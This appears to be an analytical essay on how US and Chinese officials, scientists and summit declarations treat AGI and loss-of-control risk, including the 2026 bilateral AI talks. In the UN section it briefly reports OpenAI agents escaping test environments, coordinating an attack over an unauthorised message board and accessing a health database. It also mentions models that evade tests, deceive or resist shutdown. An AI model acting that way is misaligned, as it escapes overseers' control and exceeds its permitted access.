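Congress is divided and mostly silent. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online analysis, one AI model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them. The search found nothing substantial about AI from 151 members. The analysis lists 21 who take AGI seriously, but describes seven of them as mainly or only concerned about losing a race to China. Representative Nancy Mace, for example, said that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".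 The scores are noisy, and politicians don't always vote the way they talk. But the seven illustrate a problem for the shared-interest argument, because convincing a politician that AI will be extremely powerful can make them more afraid of China instead of AI.

At the other end of the range, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI until regulations were in place, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

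Representative Don Beyer, who is studying machine learning, argued that even a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe deserves attention because "one in a 1000 happens". In the race model, a state that saw a risk that small would join a pause only if its C was at least 263, meaning it considered catastrophe hundreds of times worse than defeat. Beyer may well hold that view, but the Pentagon's strategy suggests that its officials would not.

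People at the AI companies are often more worried than the government. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They asked Washington to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. Yet they work for companies that are building the technology as fast as they can, as does Amodei, who called for a slowdown. Governments that fear a catastrophe may keep racing too.

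### The range of views in China

Xi has publicly warned about losing control of AI, but he presents it as something governments can prevent. In his July 2026 speech, he said that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response could ensure that AI is "always under human control". In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one analyst suggests that Beijing might change its position after a shock, as the White House did when it saw how good new models were at hacking.

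Some of the experts closest to the government go further. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the government, the AI scientist Zeng Yi and two other experts took part in a panel with Sanders in April 2026. According to Tsinghua, all four experts thought it plausible that advanced AI would become uncontrollable if governments did nothing, and warned that current assessments might underestimate the risk. Zeng added that scientists have no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". According to MIRI, Xue, Zeng and Yao all help lead China's AI safety institute.

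Other leading scientists' views are harder to classify. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of these scientists in detail, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen. Huang, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but later argued for building better defences rather than slowing AI down. Zhou, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

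Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, thinks a machine cannot be both intelligent and completely obedient. In 2022, he said people had "already lost control" of AI even though it was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, which is a much milder claim than an American reader might assume.

These scientists may also expect the danger to come later. Huang has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045, while the median guess among the American national security practitioners was 2032. One scientist's forecast can't represent a country's views, but a government that expects AGI in 20 years has less reason to pause today, however dangerous it thinks AGI will be.

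There is less evidence about researchers at Chinese companies. The professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed considered the companies too practical to think about superintelligence. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, took rapid progress seriously but feared American companies more than AI itself.

China's future elite seemed less worried about AI than its leading scientists. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities (*Survey*, 2024). Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. More students opposed a six-month pause in AI development (43%) than supported it (35%), whereas majorities of American adults supported a pause in 2023 polls. Yet 61% of the students doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Many of them evidently wanted cooperation for reasons other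 than fear of extinction.

### How experts' beliefs reach governments

Chinese scientists who worry about AI risk have unusually good access to the state, since several run state-backed laboratories or help lead the safety institute. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment before the leadership settles on a policy, and that their ideas help shape that policy. But these scientists have to compete with officials who want growth. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that China has put more emphasis on using AI since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

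In the United States, AI companies have more influence. Many practitioners in the 2026 survey said the government lacked the expertise to check companies' claims, and some feared companies would use this to shape policy for profit. Officials may also not see the most important evidence. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

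Experts without access turn to open letters, lobbying and sympathetic legislators. Sanders organised the April panel because AI developers acknowledge that they could lose control of their systems, according to his office's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. The campaign group ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), and more than 110 British lawmakers had joined its campaign to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. Few of these politicians can commit their country to a pause.

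Access alone isn't enough either. Most of the 111 American practitioners had worked in government, and several pointed out that the government has no framework for acting on a warning that AI is escaping control. An official may fully believe such a warning and still not know who has the authority to respond.

Prominent experts who worry about AI risk but have little influence over policy can mislead a rival government about what their own government will do. A Chinese official who reads the open letters and the Sanders bill might conclude that the United States is ready to pause AI development. An American official who reads MIRI's memo might conclude the same about China. Either government could then pause alone while the other kept racing to develop AI.

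Public opinion puts only weak pressure on leaders. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In September 2026, more than two-thirds of voters supported the approach in the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams. American voters would therefore probably accept a pause, but few seem likely to punish a president who refuses one. The Chinese public is more optimistic. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries still found people in Asia more excited about AI and people in North America more nervous. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections,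 but they would have to explain a pause to a public that expects to gain from AI.

### How far the disagreement is real

People in both countries face pressures that affect what they say. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party, and the students in the 2024 survey had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid. The students' support for cooperation with the United States matches government policy, so some of them may have given the safe answer. The Chinese scientists' warnings are harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners, because the scientists delivered many of them in Chinese, at events in China, with no English version. In the United States, academics worry about looking foolish, and companies have investors to impress.

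Translation adds uncertainty. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they asked about "frontier AI" instead. A 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote lists the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of danger from AGI, but it sometimes uses "consciousness" to mean an ability to learn efficiently and sometimes to mean something that lets AI evade control. This ambiguity makes it easy to miscount Chinese warnings about loss of control.

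The evidence of agreement also relies on a small group of people. Zeng appears in Wasil and Durgin's collection, in MIRI's memo and on the Sanders panel. David Krueger, also on that panel, co-wrote the interview study. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026) reports that many experts on both sides of unofficial US–China dialogues have similar concerns. She has seen this first-hand, but people who attend such dialogues are more likely than their colleagues to think that the two countries have something to discuss.

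Despite these weaknesses, the available figures suggest that experts differ more within each country than between the two. The regional medians in the survey by Grace and colleagues were five percentage points apart on one question and identical on another, while the middle half of estimates from American national security practitioners spanned 60 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the questions were different. In China, views range from Zeng, who sees no way to make superintelligence safe, to the many students who see no threat to humanity.

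An American and a Chinese safety researcher probably agree with each other more than either does with a sceptical colleague at home, which is moderately encouraging for cooperation between experts. The outlook for cooperation between governments is less encouraging, because when opinion within a country varies this much, its policy depends on which experts its leaders happen to trust.

It is still unclear whether the leaders themselves disagree. Trump and Xi talk about the danger differently, but Trump has signed rules that require controllable military AI, and Xi has not slowed China's development. No comparable survey of Chinese officials seems to be public. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao recommends that the two countries discuss their frameworks for thinking about risk. They could also survey officials on both sides anonymously, using the same questions in an agreed translation. Some officials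 would still give the answers their superiors wanted, but each government would learn more about the other's fears than it can from speeches.

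## What summit declarations agree on and what they leave out

Since 2023, the governments of both countries have helped negotiate joint texts on AI risk. Nobody has surveyed the two countries' leaders about it, but the texts at least show what each government was willing to sign. The best-known texts come from four summits and are not legally binding.

| Text | Who signed | Words on severe risk | Words on human control | Duty on safety |
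|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | None, except to "as appropriate act" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | "severe risks" | AI that may "evade human oversight" | A plan to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
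| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK, and two regional bodies | None | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, China, Russia and the UK | None | None | None |

### How the warnings disappeared

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the only one of the four texts to use the word "catastrophic". The attending governments wrote that harm from AI could be deliberate or unintentional, and that cybersecurity and biotechnology especially concerned them. They gave AI developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but asked them only for "context-appropriate" transparency. They also noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances.

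On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies went further with a statement on testing frontier models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit (UK government, 2024). The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) also records their promise to coordinate research.

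The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has the most precise description of loss of control. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it got around safeguards, deceived people, or copied and adapted itself without explicit human permission. Unlike many later national rules, the statement covers both a model's ability to do these things and its tendency to do them.

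The ministers also came closest to creating a duty. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as a commitment to develop shared thresholds, which is stronger than the ministers' wording. At the same summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. No government made a comparable promise in any of the four texts.

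China took part in the Seoul ministers' meeting but didn't sign the statement. Four months later, Chinese regulators warned in their first safety framework that AI could escape control. China's reasons for not signing therefore probably had more to do with the forum, which the United States and its partners dominated, than with disagreement about that danger.

In their statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention thresholds, catastrophe or human control. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, and the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

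The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Governments said it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and used the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out a day later than expected. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the summit's close, is almost identical to the final text, so a dispute over wording probably didn't cause the delay. India may have been collecting signatures, and it continued to do so afterwards, when three more countries joined within days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports.

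The growing number of participants partly explains this change. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain limited its summit to about 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Many of the newcomers have no frontier AI companies and care more about getting access to AI. France, Germany, Japan and India signed all four texts, so the weaker wording doesn't mean they stopped believing in the danger.

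In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas welcomed the Paris statement's shift in focus from existential threats to human rights and work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### How vague wording gains signatures

A declaration can attract governments with very different beliefs if it names a danger without giving a probability, leaves "control" undefined and doesn't specify when anyone must act. The table breaks down one sentence of the Bletchley text as an example.

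| Words in the declaration | What a worried government could take them to mean | What an unworried government could take them to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial risks" | Human extinction or a permanent loss of power | Costly accidents and fraud |
| "may arise from" | Will probably happen if governments do nothing | Can't be ruled out |
| "potential intentional misuse or" | A state or company using obedient AI to dominate others | Criminals using chatbots |
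| "unintended issues of control" | AI systems that resist being switched off | Faulty software that engineers will fix |
| "relating to alignment with human intent" | AI pursuing goals of its own | Products that misunderstand their users |

The last phrase also doesn't specify whose intent matters. The Chinese Communist Party could take it to mean the party's intent, while an American company could take it to mean its customers' intent. Each could then promise to keep AI aligned while building systems the other would consider out of control.

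A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and one that puts it at 0.01% could both sign this sentence honestly. But in the race model, if both considered a catastrophe equally bad, with a C of 1.5, the first would join a pause and the second would refuse.

Such a signature is therefore weak evidence of what a government believes. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China is worried enough to pause. If a worried government would certainly sign a vague declaration and an unworried one would sign it 95% of the time, China's signature raises the American estimate only to 51%. Suppose instead that the declaration required governments to withdraw any model that evaded human oversight, and that worried governments would sign it 80% of the time and unworried ones 20% of the time. China's signature would then raise the estimate to 80%. Fewer governments would sign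 the stricter text, but each signature would be more informative because unworried governments would usually refuse.

A government could also mistake a rival's signature on a vague declaration for proof that the rival was ready to limit its AI development. There is no sign that Washington or Beijing made this mistake after the Bletchley summit. Diplomats know how declarations are negotiated, and both countries kept investing in AI.

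### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The Paris statement didn't mention catastrophic risk, so the two governments' refusal to sign it doesn't show that they reject international work on that risk.

Britain objected that the declaration contained too little about security. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street also said the declaration didn't reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

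Critics doubted the British government's reasons for not signing. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered in Computer Weekly whether Britain was trying to please Trump and American investors. The prime minister's office denied that it had followed the US.

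The United States declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that the Vice President told the summit he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. He also warned other countries against cheap AI from authoritarian states, which he compared to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. The speech is good evidence that the administration worried more about regulation and China than about runaway AI, but it doesn't show that this was why the United States refused to sign.

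A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration. Neither it nor the Paris declaration mentions catastrophe, so the two countries' views on that risk can't explain why they signed only the second. Other differences between the texts probably explain the American decisions. The New Delhi declaration leaves out the Paris references to gender equality, sustainability and the UN's new AI bodies, and it promises to respect national sovereignty. The United States could sign it without changing its position. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the head of the American delegation repeated that week that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

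That delegate was Trump's science adviser, and his speech goes further than the declaration his government signed. Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and isolates developing countries. This is a disagreement about risk, or at least about how much attention it deserves, that the list of signatories does not show.

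Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its earlier explanation. The New Delhi text contains even less about national security and nothing about global governance, the two subjects Britain had found lacking in Paris. Britain may have wanted good relations with India, or may have decided that such declarations no longer mattered enough to refuse. The United States also signed, so Britain did not risk annoying Washington by signing.

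### Military AI

A separate series of summits covers Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint included keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

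China's refusal is again weak evidence of how it views the danger. Two months later, President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted the principle directly with the United States, but not through a summit that American allies had organised.

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not endorse them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

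Two weeks later, the much vaguer New Delhi declaration attracted more than twice as many signatures, including those of both powers. Vagueness can't explain the whole difference, because military AI is also a more sensitive subject than AI for schools and farms. But both summit series suggest that the two powers readily sign texts that require nothing of them and are much more selective about specific ones.

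### The United Nations

UN members agreed in 2024 to create two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. The Paris signatories supported both. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

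The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and planned for its co-chairs to summarise the discussion, so governments could take part without accepting new obligations. Kratsios still opposed the Dialogue, complaining in New Delhi that it maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He objected partly to the UN's view of the danger and partly to the UN having any role.

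According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly debate in September; five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The UN Secretary-General named runaway AI as one of three existential threats.

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Shortly before, the scientific panel had published a brief on the July incident at Hugging Face. It described how several OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health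 statistics.

The invited speakers made the shared-interest argument almost word for word. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" and that no member would choose, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that rival countries had sometimes come together for "shared interests" when faced with a powerful new technology, and that they should do so again now.

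Their practical proposals were more specific than anything in the summit declarations:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports.
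- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats.
- Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would remove some of the vagueness in the Bletchley text, because governments would have to decide which failures of control count.

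The governments' answers, which another Xinhua report summarises in Chinese, divided them unexpectedly over international oversight of AI. France's foreign minister said AI capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and called for global rules under the UN. China's ambassador asked for equal attention to development and safety. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's representative said that human control over AI was the first requirement, but that each state should choose its own controls.

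Russia and the United States both wanted national rules, while China and France both preferred the UN. The division doesn't match how worried each government sounded, since Russia put human control first and still opposed common rules. Similar differences over central and national governance had already appeared at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The title of dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026) suggests that the argument is hard to settle because China associates American leadership with domination, while the United States associates the UN with foreign control over its companies.

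### Whether a common scientific assessment has helped

At Bletchley, governments promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risk. The main result is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. If governments disagreed mostly because they had different information, the report should have brought them closer together.

The summit declarations reflect little of the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition, which had more than 100 contributors, appeared about a week before the Paris summit, where governments dropped the earlier warnings about severe risk. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, where governments dropped the word "risk" altogether. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed.

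Summit texts are a poor measure of what states believe, however, and government policy is a slightly better one. In 2026, China and the United States both published more specific rules about AI that hacks or disobeys. But escaped agents and powerful hacking models probably prompted these rules more than a scientific report did, and it's hard to separate the two influences.

The report is also limited because the experts disagree about loss of control, so it can narrow the differences between governments only as far as the evidence allows. A government that reads it carefully will learn why the experts disagree, but it can still choose whichever view suits its policy.

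The AI report's writers have the final say over its content, so the report can state alarming findings plainly, but governments can easily ignore those findings. The experts on the UN's AI panel are similarly independent. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording but makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later.

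The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident is a more promising model. It gave every member of the Security Council the same account of a real event. In the reported speeches, governments argued mostly about who should respond and very little about what had happened. Agreement on such facts could help two governments decide in advance which test results would show that control was failing, though it won't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

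### A failure to agree, or a forum kept open

A sceptic could say that vague declarations hide a failure to agree. The wording weakened even as evidence of dangerous AI behaviour grew, the plan for shared thresholds disappeared from the texts, and the United States signed in New Delhi while rejecting global governance outright. On this view, signing makes governments look as if they are dealing with the problem, which reduces the pressure on them to act.

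A vague text may still keep governments talking until their beliefs change. The ozone negotiations are a good precedent. In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which did not limit CFCs. It committed countries to research and cooperation, and gave them somewhere to negotiate when they became more worried. If the negotiators had insisted on firm limits in 1985, the skeptical countries might not have joined.

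The AI summits have done some of the same work as the Vienna Convention. They produced the safety report and the companies' commitments, and they helped connect government testing institutes. But the convention was a treaty about one danger, so every later meeting had to return to the ozone layer. Each host of an AI summit can choose a new theme, and the themes have moved from safety to action to impact. This makes the summits much less useful when governments change their beliefs about the risk. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series.

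After the incidents of July 2026, the UN Security Council took up loss of control. Its members could discuss the danger openly, but any of the five permanent members can veto a binding decision. The evidence so far fits the sceptical view of the summits better than the hopeful one, while the UN bodies are too new to judge. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in 2027, could restore the Seoul ministers' paragraph on AI that evades human oversight and see which governments are now willing to sign it.

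## The US–China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither accepted any limit on what its companies may build. Shortly before the Washington meeting, the head of a leading American AI company had proposed a slowdown that both countries would join, but neither government pursued it.

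The two efforts are a good test of the shared-interest argument. The slowdown could work only if each side believed that the other really feared AI, and it failed partly because people in China doubted the motives behind it. The talks and the channel depended much less on that belief, and the two governments agreed on them within a week.

### An agreement to talk

The Biden administration held AI talks with China in 2024, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, "the two sides expected to have different conversations about AI". The Americans mainly wanted to discuss the technology's risks, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss US export controls.

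In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, didn't think there would be any such discussions if China were ahead. He expected the United States to put in place "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". He was speaking on American television, where this was probably well received. But some Chinese officials may already have suspected that AI safety was a way for the leading country to write the rules, and his remarks gave them good evidence.

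In June, People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for working with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The "AI Iron Curtain" in the article's title probably refers to American restrictions on technology.

One possible bargain is "chips for safety", in which Washington eases its export controls and Beijing commits to stronger safety measures. In the race models, a worried government could offer an unconvinced one a similar reward. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable.

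China may not want American chips as a reward. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that reportedly none had arrived, because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases. If Beijing would rather build its own chips than rely on American ones, Washington has less to offer than it may think.

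By July, officials were planning a session before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that they would discuss powerful models that could change the military balance, help attackers break into critical infrastructure and disrupt labour markets, but did not list loss of control as a topic.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the world pace the development of frontier AI, with China's cooperation. He also urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. Beijing rejected the proposal, though news reports differ on which ministry issued the rejection. Chinese critics suspected that Amodei wanted to keep China behind. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published his widely shared attack on American AI companies the next day.

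A pause had little more support in Washington. Some members of Congress wanted one, including the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, but other politicians rejected the idea, and Trump opposed new limits.

Chinese officials could dismiss what Amodei said without thinking he was lying. Someone who sincerely feared loss of control might well ask for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without losing it. Someone who only wanted to hold China back would also ask for both, so the proposal was weak evidence of his motive.

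Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that Amodei's real motive is fear of AI. If a sincere person would propose a slowdown with chip controls 40% of the time and an insincere one 35% of the time, hearing the proposal raises the official's estimate only to 53%. Suppose instead that Amodei had proposed the slowdown without chip controls, and that a sincere person would do this 30% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. The estimate would then rise to 75%. The warning about AI is the same in both cases, but the second proposal benefits the US less.

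None of this affects whether Amodei is right about the danger. In the same month, Chinese regulators published their own warnings about models that evade tests and resist shutdown. Beijing turned down the slowdown even though its officials accepted part of the reasoning behind it, which suggests that a shared danger is not enough for cooperation.

### What a convincing signal would cost

A signal is credible when sending it requires a sacrifice that a dishonest sender would not make. The model by Roussel and colleagues can provide a rough estimate of how large that sacrifice must be for governments. Suppose two equally capable states expect to race, and one of them can make a gesture that would persuade its rival to pause.

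- A worried state, with a C of 1.5, scores 0.20 in a race and 0.50 in a joint pause. It gains 0.30 if the gesture works.
- An unworried state, with a C of 0.5, scores 0.35 in a race. It could persuade its rival to pause and then race alone, which scores 0.53. It gains about 0.18 from the deception.

Both states would make a gesture that lowered their own payoff by less than 0.18, so such a gesture would not show that a state is worried. Only the worried state would make one that lowered its payoff by between 0.18 and 0.30. A safe win is worth 1 in this model, so a convincing gesture requires giving up roughly a fifth to a third of that value, far more than a speech does. A demand that benefits the state making it raises that state's payoff, so it is not convincing either.

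Inspections reduce how much a worried state must give up to show that it is sincere. If inspectors had an even chance of exposing the deception early enough for the rival to rejoin the race, the unworried state would gain only 0.09 from it on average. A gesture that meant giving up 0.10 would then be enough.

An AI company could make such a sacrifice by delaying its next model for a fixed period whatever its competitors did, or by supporting limits on American as well as Chinese computing power. A government could offer to suspend some of its export controls while talks continued. Each of these steps would hurt whoever took it, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its customers. Sincere people therefore often choose signals that require less sacrifice, and nobody believes them.

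American officials have a reason to discount Xi's warnings about losing control of AI, just as Chinese officials have a reason to discount Amodei's. China is behind on the most advanced chips, so a slowdown that applied mainly to the leading country would help China catch up.

### The Washington summit

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Despite its title, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. The American side emphasized AI more. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that US officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

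On the morning of the 24 September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House later that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

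The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Xi was repeating an established policy that combines rapid development with safeguards, and his government had just rejected a slowdown. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had used the same phrase in August, when it also compared development and security to the two wings of a bird. If Trump meant only that neither country wanted to hold AI back, he was probably right about China.

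Each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House issued *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes.

| | China's list | The American list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
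| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Nothing agreed | Both sides will say "super intelligence" |

The two lists match closely except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both countries had agreed to adopt Trump's new term. China's list, released within hours, uses "AI" throughout. Either China agreed to the term and then did not use it, or the Americans mistook politeness for agreement.

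For now, the difference has little practical effect, because "SI" and "AI" have the same legal meaning in the United States. But if the new definition Trump has requested covered only very advanced systems, Washington might think an accident with an ordinary AI agent fell outside the channel, while Beijing still expected a warning.

The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation includes Xi's sentence about human control of AI, but the eight results do not, though they cover matters as minor as the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. Even China, therefore, did not present human control of AI as something the two governments had agreed on.

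The two sides did agree to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Three months earlier, the White House had promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". Wang was talking about the relationship as a whole, but American AI policy seems hard to reconcile with his definition.

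### Shenzhen and the promise about military AI

Bessent said in a speech that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's list includes neither topic.

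On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. China's account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and in a longer version in Chinese. The American account comes mostly from television interviews with Trump and Bessent.

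| | China's account | Trump and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must always remain under human control | People must be involved in military decisions |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | No major operation without a human |
| Limits on AI | Guard against safety risks | "minimum guardrails", undefined |
| "Super intelligence" | Only in the Chinese text, as Trump's words | Used for AI in general |
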